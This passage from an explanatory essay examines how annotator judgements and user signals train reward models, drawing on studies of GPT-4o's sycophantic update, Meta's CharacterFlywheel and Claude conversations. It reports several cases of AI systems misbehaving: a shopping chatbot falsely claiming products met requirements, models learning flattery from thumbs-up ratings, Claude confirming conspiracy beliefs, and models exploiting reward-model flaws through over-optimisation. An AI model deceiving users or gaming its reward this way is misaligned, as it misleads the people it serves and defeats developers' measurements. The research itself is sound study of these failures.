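| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots' initial ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either one. The first chatbot had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. Its average rating later fell by 1.09 points, which probably understates buyers' disappointment, because the average includes people who bought nothing and so learned nothing new.

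Both ratings came from an artificial setting in which participants didn't spend their own money and researchers chose what they were supposed to want. But the same people rated the same conversation twice, so the experiment isolates the effect of learning the outcome better than a comparison of two websites could. Immediate ratings predicted later satisfaction well for the second chatbot, which was more truthful, but poorly for the first.

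People working on a task themselves can still misjudge how much a model helps if they don't see the outcome. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people solved crosswords with help from several language models and found one, TextDavinci, significantly more helpful than the others. But it significantly improved their letter accuracy in only one of the five puzzles, and they did worse with it in another. The researchers suggest that its wrong answers seemed helpful because they were fluent and confident.

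### Where comparison tasks and real work agree

Outsiders can often make the same choice as a user when they see the same evidence. Zhuo and colleagues gave 470 of BigCodeArena's comparisons to two experienced programmers, who ran the code without knowing how the users had voted. One agreed with the users 80.4 per cent of the time and the other 86.0 per cent. The programmers agreed with each other 83.2 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with the users. Many of the disagreements involved two working programs that handled inputs or errors differently.

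This is the most encouraging result for annotation, but the case was favourable because the programmers had up to ten minutes for each comparison and could test the programs. Some of the original votes also came from 15 volunteers who had been asked by the researchers to try varied prompts and who may not have needed the programs they requested.

Agreement between settings also seems to improve when the tasks match. BigCodeArena's overall ranking correlated at 0.50 with the ranking on WebDev Arena, a site for comparing AI-made web applications. When Zhuo and colleagues used only BigCodeArena's basic web-page category, the correlation rose to 0.68. With so few models, the rise could be due to chance, but it fits Copilot Arena's finding that the kind of task affects which model people prefer.

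Outside annotators' preferences are less likely to match users' own when the task is writing summaries than when it is writing code. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* reports that people who worked with the models on summaries judged the models' performance differently from outside annotators. An outsider can't run a summary to see whether it works, and may not know which details the reader needed.

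None of these studies had the same people judge the same answers both as annotators and in their own work. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants saw pairs of imaginary emails that differed in urgency, effort, type and the importance of the sender, and chose which one they would rather have an AI help them write. They then ranked those four considerations by importance. Their rankings poorly predicted their choices. But both were collected in an artificial setting where nobody had a real email to send, so either could differ from what the same people would do with their own inbox.

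## Is feedback from a deployed product a better guide?

If comparison tasks miss some of what people care about in their own work, developers could try to learn from that work directly. People who use a deployed product leave user signals, which are actions a developer can read as feedback, such as giving a thumbs-up, asking for a correction or continuing a chat. Unlike annotations, these signals come from the product's actual users, who are doing their own tasks and have a stake in the results.

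Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. ChatGPT already shows some users two answers and asks which they prefer. But nobody pays users to be careful, and the company can't test them with questions of its own, as it can with annotators. Cai and Li therefore propose taking the two answers from different models, one better than the other, and watching how often each user picks the better model:

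P(user picks the better model's answer) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

Here p is how often a fully attentive person would pick the better model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (random clicking) to 1. If p is 0.74, a user with an η of 0.5 would pick the better model 62 per cent of the time. The company would estimate η from each user's record and train only on feedback from attentive users.

In Cai and Li's tests, dropping the least attentive fifth of simulated users raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point by one to six percentage points. The attentive choices came from a reward model and the rest were random, so the tests don't show whether real users behave this way. The main version of the method also assumes that all attentive users favour the better model equally often. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and the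 company would discard the kind of difference in preference that makes user data valuable.

### Learning from what users type next

Few users press a feedback button. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 1 to 3 per cent. Many more users reply to the AI, and their replies sometimes reveal what they thought of its answer.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such replies. They started from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had an AI model classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82 per cent expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. For the full dataset, the AI model sorted replies into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers then dropped the ambiguous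 middle level, which left about 186,000 examples. The labels are still partly guesses. For instance, a relevant follow-up question counts as mild approval, although people also ask one when an answer was unclear.

The reward model learns how likely a user's satisfaction, y, is to exceed each of the remaining levels, numbered 1 to 4:

score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6. Nobody has to compare two answers, so the score avoids the problem of joint evaluation. The table compares the larger of the two WildReward models with eight conventional reward models on standard tests.

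| Test (per cent correct) | WildReward | Conventional models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 84.8 to 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard cases | 69.7 | 42.1 to 62.8 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 60.6 to 64.4 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 59.2 to 64.6 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 59.7 to 70.2 |

WildReward did best on the hard cases of RM-Bench, which test whether a reward model can pick the factually correct answer when style and length favour the wrong one. Peng and colleagues think this is because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. Some of the lead may also come from the underlying language model, Qwen3, which is newer than those behind the conventional reward models. In a cleaner comparison, taking the same amount of data from ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models, and few companies could match that diversity with hired annotators.

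These tests mostly measure whether a reward model agrees with somebody else's labels, so they show that user replies contain much of the same information as annotation. They don't show that the replies are a better guide to users. Peng and colleagues ran one test closer to that question, on 948 held-out WildChat answers. WildReward was much better than conventional models at telling well-received answers from badly received ones, but the same AI pipeline had labelled the training and test data, which gave WildReward an advantage.

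WildReward was also useful for choosing training examples. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, averaged 58.1 per cent across six benchmarks before this training. Its average rose to 62.6 per cent with examples that WildReward chose, and to 60.4 per cent with examples that a conventional reward model chose.

Users' complaints can also teach a model the wrong thing. Some users in WildChat objected when the chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such objections, about 0.3 per cent of the dataset. When they trained the smaller model without the corrections, its accuracy at preferring proper refusals fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent, while its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests rose from 72 to 97 per cent. The complaints were presumably sincere and may have been accurate records of what those users wanted, but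 a developer would still not want to train on them.

### Corrections that AI judges overlook

Developers could ask a strong AI model to find the faults in an answer instead of waiting for users to complain. To test what the complaints add, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 real cases in which a user had objected to an answer and had language models rewrite the answer with or without seeing the objection. The larger of two models fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the feedback and 70 per cent without it. The smaller one fixed it in 53 per cent with the feedback and 26 per cent without it.

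Unsurprisingly, a model fixes more problems when someone points them out, but the AI judges that developers often use to decide whether a change has helped can miss the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where only the rewrite with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong AI judge which rewrite was better. It chose the fixed answer in only 34 per cent of cases from the larger model and 54 per cent from the smaller one. Otherwise it chose the answer that still had the fault, or declared a tie. The judge seemed to favour improvements in style, so a developer who relied on it might conclude that user feedback was useless.

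The figures for real conversations are rough, because they rely on a second AI model's labels of whether each problem had been fixed, and these agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.81 in a parallel experiment where the researchers had planted the errors, for example by deleting the condition that limited a database command to inactive accounts. Feedback helped there too, raising the larger model's success from 86.3 to 95.6 per cent and the smaller model's from 42.7 to 77.9 per cent. But in both experiments the models only rewrote individual answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect feedback to help in training as well, but haven't tested it.

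Detailed feedback helped more than a bare complaint. In a smaller test with planted errors, telling the smaller model how to fix the error raised its success by 31.6 points, while telling it only that the answer was wrong raised it by 10.3. A thumbs-down is closer to the second kind of feedback. Many corrections also apply only to the person who makes them. An AI model judged that only 47.9 per cent of the real feedback would hold for other people asking the same question. For example, a complaint that a pasta recipe isn't vegan tells the developer what one user wants but could mislead them about what other people want from a pasta recipe.

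### Mouse and gaze traces

People who leave no comment on an answer still have to read it, and how they read can help predict which answers they prefer. Chang and colleagues recorded people's mouse movements as they read AI answers and used a webcam to estimate where they looked. A reward model that used only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred in 55 per cent of cases, barely better than guessing. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised its accuracy to 64 per cent. The mouse data helped more than the gaze data, partly because readers have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer.

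Chang and colleagues' data came from 59 recruited crowdworkers, although they describe this as evidence for feedback "in the wild". The workers picked topics from a list, had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on them, and knew that a webcam was tracking their eyes. People reading for their own purposes might skim or leave. The researchers also used all of the data to select the 50 most informative measurements, then tested the model on parts of the same data, which probably inflated the 64 per cent slightly.

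### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving user signals is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had found such ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it concluded that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also concluded that the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

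Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model while others kept the old one. The results suggested that people liked the new model. Its standard offline evaluations also looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend time chatting with each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' unease and completed the rollout on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see something was wrong, and the next day it began returning users to the previous version.

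The evidence doesn't show that the thumbs-up button caused all of this. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's account, published a week after the launch, was an early assessment that didn't test each change separately. The A/B test is more instructive. It was about as realistic as a test can be, with real users asking their own questions, but its results were misleading because it measured whether people liked the model. Employees who chatted with the model to judge it noticed more, even though their setting was more artificial. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch based on such impressions even when the A/B results look good.

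### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta has published a much fuller account of training on user data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed seven of them before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight afterwards.

Nie and colleagues had millions of users but relied mainly on annotators. Some annotators read conversations from real traffic and judged the last reply, while others chatted with a character and judged each reply as they went. They ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model trained on these rankings supplied the main reward. Smaller models predicted user signals, such as whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up. The team used these signals only as a supplement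 because they remained noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas it could control what went into the annotators' data.

The predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up agreed well with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. But in a small study, the team found four biases that made user signals unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning:

- Users often ignore an early clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer. A model trained on these reactions favours a long answer over asking what the user meant.
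- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the AI is thanking them or wishing them good night. The model learns that flattery earns approval.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images. The model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the activity, without learning what makes a reply good.
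- A user who is already happy with the conversation may react well to a mediocre reply. The model then learns to look at the mood of earlier messages instead of the quality of the latest one.

These biases can arise even when users are careful and sincere, because users give a thumbs-up in reaction to a whole situation, while a developer wants to use it as a score for one reply. An annotation page has its own faults, but it makes clear which reply the annotator is judging. After finding these biases, the team used the two most reliable signals, continuing and thumbs-up, only as extra scores when selecting good replies for the model to imitate.

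Meta tested each new version on randomly chosen users for seven days, typically with 10 per cent of traffic on the new model and 10 per cent on the old one. It measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week during which a user engaged at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the launch improved on their predecessors. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

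This is fairly good evidence that annotators can judge what will keep other people chatting, but other things also changed between versions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of annotation. The ability to make images, for example, added 1.7 per cent to breadth in one test. The conversations that the annotators judged also came partly from real use, and how recent they are seems to matter. When the team trained the same model on prompts from its latest users instead of prompts collected with earlier versions, depth was 10.6 per cent higher. Real use may therefore be more valuable for supplying cases than for judging them.

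### Version 12

Version 12 was the exception among the eight. Before each release, the team checked how often its reward models scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's. Successful versions usually scored higher between 50 and 65 per cent of the time. Version 12 scored higher 70.7 per cent of the time on conversations from user traffic, but only 43.7 per cent on conversations from internal testing. When real users tried it, breadth barely changed (+0.05 per cent) and depth fell by 2.9 per cent.

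Nie and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could no longer score reliably. Version 12 also used a lot of emojis, and the team later reduced them. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60 per cent, treats anything above 65 per cent as a warning, and watches for disagreement between the two kinds of traffic. These limits are based on only a few versions. Still, in this case the reward model was wrong about real users even with prompts from their own conversations. The score based on those conversations was misleading, while the score based on staff and contractors trying out the product pointed in the right direction.

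Calling version 12 a failure, or the others successes, also depends on treating engagement as the goal. Meta's stated target was engagement, which doesn't measure benefit to users. A depth gain of 19.4 per cent could mean that people enjoyed the characters more, or that they found it harder to stop talking to them. A seven-day test of usage can't show which happened.

### Doing more of something without wanting it

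Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this problem to a party where a guest empties a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

Their model divides a person into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's wishes as what the person really wants. Someone scrolls through a series of items, each worth v on average to the considered self, at a cost of W in time that they could have spent elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that the considered self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item draws the impulsive self straight into the next one, a quality that Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".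 The average number of items viewed and the average net benefit are:

items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers the extra items they couldn't resist, which cost time and give nothing back. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. A platform could then lengthen visits in two ways:

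| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes lengthen the visit from five items to eight, so a platform that recorded only visit length could not tell them apart, even though one makes the user better off and the other makes them worse off. If the platform kept increasing p, visits would reach ten items, at which point the net benefit would be zero. Beyond that, the considered self would stop visiting, so the platform would see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quit.

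This model shows what could happen, but not how often it does. Kleinberg and colleagues don't assume that all content that keeps people wanting more is bad, since people may also value it. It's also debatable whether people's considered preferences should always take priority over their impulses. Someone who plans to spend the evening on their tax return but spends it joking with a chatbot hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But a developer can't settle these questions by collecting more of the same behaviour, because a user who sends another message within ten minutes may be delighted, hooked, or still waiting for a usable answer.

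### Training on automatic choices

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested a related idea about prejudice. People's snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than their careful ones, so an algorithm trained on snap decisions should be more prejudiced too. In a laboratory experiment, people chose films recommended by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested that they belonged to the chooser's own group or another one. People favoured their own group, especially when rushed. A recommendation algorithm trained on the rushed choices showed more bias than one trained on the unhurried ones.

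Agan and colleagues next examined two Facebook algorithms. One ranks friends' posts in the News Feed, where people scroll and react fairly automatically. The other suggests new friends, whom people reported choosing more deliberately. In the United States, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than users' own ratings of the posts would justify. Posts from the user's own group in the bottom quarter of those ratings ranked nearly as high as posts from outside it in the next quarter up. The same happened in India between Hindus and Muslims. The researchers detected no bias in the friend suggestions in either country.

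The Facebook results don't establish the cause on their own, because the two algorithms differ in many ways besides how much thought goes into their data. People might also have rated posts by friends from other groups more highly than they felt, to avoid seeming prejudiced. Agan and colleagues reply that the participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that the same concern should have affected their ratings of suggested friends. The laboratory experiment is better evidence of the cause, since only the time pressure differed.

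Someone who chooses slowly in a laboratory may come closer to their own considered view than someone scrolling at home, so data from real use are not necessarily more authentic. User signals also differ in this respect. Accepting a suggestion in Copilot Arena puts code into a file that the programmer will have to keep working with, while a thumbs-up takes a moment and commits the user to nothing.

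Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe the general mistake as predicting one thing while hoping for another. A recommender system predicts clicks, but its designers hope to find users' preferences. An algorithm that copies a radiologist predicts what the radiologist says in the moment, but the hospital wants the radiologist's considered judgement.

### Harmful conversations with good ratings

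Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this gap in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They used AI classifiers to find conversations with "disempowerment potential", those that could distort the user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Claude confirmed some users' beliefs in elaborate conspiracies and wrote romantic messages for others to send word for word. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations.

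The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. If users had noticed the problem and disliked it, the share should have been lower.

The ratings can't show that users preferred the risky replies to safer ones, because nobody offered them a safer reply to the same message. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked other parts of it. The mix of people who leave ratings changes over time, too. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users will leave a rating to complain about them, and emotional conversations will make up more of the data even if they are no more common.

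A separate experiment tested whether training would reward such replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite them, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model of the kind used to train AI assistants to select the best answer. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the full set. So this reward model didn't favour such replies, as the raw user ratings appeared to, but it wouldn't have discouraged them either. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes classified near-identical answers differently.

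The Claude data suggest that collecting user ratings later, as Liang and colleagues did with their shopping chatbot, would make them more reliable for only some harms. Ratings were well below average where a conversation showed that the user had already acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgement, often with signs of regret. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me". But ratings were above average where users had come to believe something false, and most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended. A shopper eventually finds out whether the television has an 8K screen, but someone whom a chatbot has convinced that the neighbours are spying on them may never get a comparable correction, and could still give the conversation a thumbs-up a year later.

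## What does a reward model inherit from the setting of its data?

Annotators' choices and user signals are both imperfect records of what users value, so a reward model trained on either will learn some mistakes. The harm depends more on whether those mistakes favour a particular kind of answer than on how many there are. Random mistakes weaken the preferences the model learns, but more data can largely correct this. A systematic error, such as a preference for polished answers that users don't share, remains however much data a developer collects, and training a language model against the reward model can make it worse.

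### Random mistakes

Cai and Li's formula for inattentive users applies to annotators too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe an annotator who judges some pairs of answers carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If careful annotators prefer answer A with probability p, and a fraction e of all choices are coin flips, the same formula becomes:

share preferring A = (1 − e)p + e/2

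If p is 80 per cent and a fifth of the choices are coin flips, the recorded share is 74 per cent. Coin flips pull every share towards 50 per cent but never past it, so the answer that careful annotators prefer still gets the majority. But if half the choices are coin flips, A's lead halves, and the developer needs about four times as many comparisons to measure it equally well.

Developers have allowed for such mistakes since the early days of RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because they occasionally choose wrongly even when one option is far better. Without this allowance, a few mistakes on obvious pairs could distort the reward model's scores.

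Reward models can tolerate a lot of random error. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large reward model in place of annotators to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on the labels. In some runs they added noise that reversed 33.6 per cent of the labels. Results still improved with more data and followed the same kind of curve, though slightly less closely. This was a fairly easy test, because the noise mostly affected pairs of similar quality, where a mistake matters least.

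Random guesses by annotators can change how a reward model ranks answers if guessing is more common for some kinds of answer than others. Suppose careful annotators prefer a long technical answer to a standard reply 80 per cent of the time, and a short answer to the same reply 70 per cent of the time. Annotators always check the short answer but guess in half of the comparisons that involve the long one. The data will then show the long answer preferred 65 per cent of the time and the short one 70 per cent, so the reward model will score the short answer higher. The non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe could have this effect if they are more common on some topics than others.

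### Usefulness and polish

A simple example shows the effect of a systematic error. Suppose each answer has a usefulness q and a polish s, which are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Annotators read quickly and don't have to use the answer, so they prefer answers with a higher r = q + 0.5s. For users, polish makes an answer slower to read and its faults harder to spot, so they value it at u = q − 0.5s. For simplicity, annotators make no random mistakes and the reward model learns r perfectly.

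If usefulness and polish both have a standard deviation of 1, r and u have a correlation of 0.6, and annotators and users prefer the same answer in about 70 per cent of random pairs. Choosing answers by r helps users in this case because most of what annotators reward is usefulness. Out of 100 answers, the one with the highest r is worth 1.7 points more to users than an average answer, while the one with the highest u would be worth 2.8 points more.

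The result changes if polish varies more. If its standard deviation is v, the correlation is:

correlation = (1 − 0.25v²) / (1 + 0.25v²)

Annotators and users agree about differences in usefulness, which gives the 1 in the top line, but disagree about differences in polish, which gives the −0.25v². The table shows the average result of using r to choose the best of 100 answers.

| Standard deviation of polish | Correlation of r and u | Pairs on which annotators and users agree | Usefulness of chosen answer | Polish of chosen answer | Value to users |
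|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 70% | 2.2 | 1.1 | +1.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.38 | 37% | 1.4 | 6.3 | −1.7 |

Annotators have the same tastes in all three rows. But when polish varies a lot, the highest-scoring answers are mostly very polished ones. When the standard deviation of polish is 2, users gain nothing from the selection, and when it is 3, they would be better off with an answer picked at random.

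A developer who tests the reward model on ordinary answers will not detect this problem. Suppose the language model's answers have a standard deviation of 1 for polish before training, and the reward model agrees with annotators on every held-back comparison. A more careful developer might ask users to compare the same answers and find that the reward model agrees with them 70 per cent of the time, which seems good enough. But training changes what the language model writes. If headings and a confident tone are easier to produce than correct reasoning, the model may start to write answers that differ mainly in polish, and agreement with users will fall after the developer has measured it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly warns that accuracy on benchmarks may be misleading, because during RLHF a reward model scores only the current language model's answers to the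 training prompts.

Selection harms users in this example only because they dislike polish. If they liked it, but less than annotators do, choosing by r would always help them, though not as much as it could. So it matters a great deal whether an effect shrinks or reverses outside the annotation setting. In Mitchell's comparison of laboratory and field studies, 14 per cent of effects reversed, so a developer whose reward model depends on many features of an answer should probably expect a few reversals.

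### Asking for facts or for judgements

Trained models pick up errors of this kind from the way developers ask for labels. In the tweet-labelling experiment by Kern and colleagues, changing the screen layout changed what models learned to label as offensive. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) had earlier found, in *Judging facts, judging norms*, that asking people to report facts rather than judge whether someone has broken a rule also affects what models learn.

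Researchers wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and a policy for comments in an online forum. For each rule, crowdworkers judged 2,000 pictures or comments. One group answered only factual questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if it had any feature the rule prohibited. A second group read the rule and said whether each item broke it.

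The two methods should have given the same results, because the rules depended only on those features, but the factual answers produced more violations. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. The difference persisted when the researchers told the factual group what the judgements were about, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when an accusation could hurt someone.

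Models trained on the factual answers were harsher too, and wrongly reported more violations than models trained on direct judgements. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20 to 40 per cent random noise to the labels, or from removing 50 to 95 per cent of the data. Unlike random noise, the harshness wouldn't average out with more labels.

Crowdworkers supplied both sets of labels, so the study doesn't show which set is closer to the decisions of real schools and landlords. The models were also classifiers, but a developer makes the same substitution by asking annotators whether a reply contains medical advice and then penalising every reply that does. The annotators might not have objected to many of those replies if asked whether the replies broke a rule.

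### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when training a language model continues to raise its scores from a reward model but its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they had a large "gold" reward model label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against these, and checked the results with the gold model.

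The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score continued to rise. Gao and colleagues related this to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the language model's answers have moved from those it gave before. One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. For this method, with d as the square root of the divergence, the results followed the formula:

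gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α is how fast the answers improve at first, and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. When d reaches 5, the score is back to zero, so the answers are no better than before training. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with βd replaced by β log d.

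Gao and colleagues think that α and β reflect different faults. Random noise in the reward model lowers α, which reduces the gain from optimisation but doesn't make it harmful. The decline that β describes comes mostly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep favouring longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

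Training the language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar over-optimisation curves for methods that do this. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and might have made it worse.

These curves don't include the error in the usefulness-and-polish example, where the reward model matches the annotators perfectly, so β is zero and the score by the annotators' standard never falls. Gao and colleagues use the gold model to represent the annotators and have no equivalent for users. They acknowledge that labels may also differ from what people really want, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A developer who stopped training at the peak of the gold curve might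 therefore already have gone too far for users.

### Do benchmark scores predict results after training?

Training a language model with every candidate reward model would be too expensive, so developers compare reward models on benchmarks, which usually measure how often a reward model picks the answer labelled as better. Agreement with these labels on ordinary answers is a reliable guide only if the reward models that score highest also produce the language models that people like most.

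Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* by training a language model with several reward models and having visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on the resulting models. Among the leading reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark, tended to produce language models that visitors liked less. Chatbot Arena's visitors are not paid to follow a developer's instructions, though their use of the site still differs from everyday use.

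One explanation is that developers had tuned their models too closely to RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) compared 31 leading open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't consistently improve results on newer benchmarks. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*. To test it, they had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. Benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. The benchmark helped to identify the worst ones, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models.

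Some reward models with high benchmark scores did badly in reinforcement learning when their base model differed from the language model's, or when they had learned from different prompts from those used in the reinforcement learning. The mismatch in prompts is a case of covariate shift, so a reward model can't simply be moved from one training setup to another. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient. They measured success with a set of standard tests, so even the correlation of 0.87 doesn't show that the benchmark predicts what users prefer.

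A reward model can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that explain their choices and found that the accuracy of the choices only weakly predicted how well language models performed after RLHF. A score that also accounted for whether the explanations were sound predicted this performance much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark. One would expect this if useful answers in a benchmark also tend to be polished. A reward model that scores answers only on polish would choose correctly there but fail when training produces polished but useless answers.

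Benchmarks for reward models that adapt to individual users predict later results less well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.14 for two older benchmarks. Its own benchmark does somewhat better, at 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. All these figures are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the researchers ranked only six reward models. With so few, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

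Other researchers are more optimistic. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests six dimensions of preference separately and reports that the results correlate strongly with the performance of the trained language models. Benchmarks may therefore become better at predicting the results of training. But a benchmark could predict those results perfectly and still miss a difference between annotators and users if annotators in the usual setting supply the labels or a developer judges success by a standard test.

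### Fresh data and limited optimisation

Developers can update the reward model with new comparisons as the language model changes, and stop training before the language model's answers change too much. If they do both, the argument goes, errors in the reward model should stay small.

Good evidence supports collecting fresh data. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering feedback during training prevented the system from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning implies that, under some simplifying assumptions, dividing the training into k equal rounds and training a new reward model for each should raise the final gold score by βd log k.

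Reward models can go out of date quickly. Nie and colleagues trained one for Meta's AI characters on annotations up to 23 September 2024. It predicted 72.5 per cent of annotators' choices in the September batch but only 57.2 per cent in the batch of 18 October. On choices that annotators made while chatting with a character themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8 to 50.3 per cent, no better than guessing. After the team added the October batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch rose to 72.1 per cent for the first kind of choice and 64.4 per cent for choices made while chatting.

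But these figures measure only how well the reward model predicts annotators. Suppose training has raised the standard deviation of polish to 3 in the earlier example. Annotators in the same setting will still prefer polished answers, so a new reward model trained on a fresh batch of their annotations will be just as wrong about users as the old one. Fresh data would correct the error only if some of it came from users, or from annotators working in conditions more like theirs.

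The argument for limited optimisation is stronger, because it doesn't depend on annotators being right. Aouad and colleagues worked out how far it is worth optimising with a given amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, the greatest possible improvement is roughly proportional to:

√min(log M, K)

M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. The developer therefore chooses the best of a limited number of answers, and the best of n random draws improves only slowly as n grows. By this formula, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40 per cent. Once K is larger than about log M, more optimisation brings no benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues ran experiments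 that support the part of the formula that concerns data, but they haven't yet tested it with human preferences.

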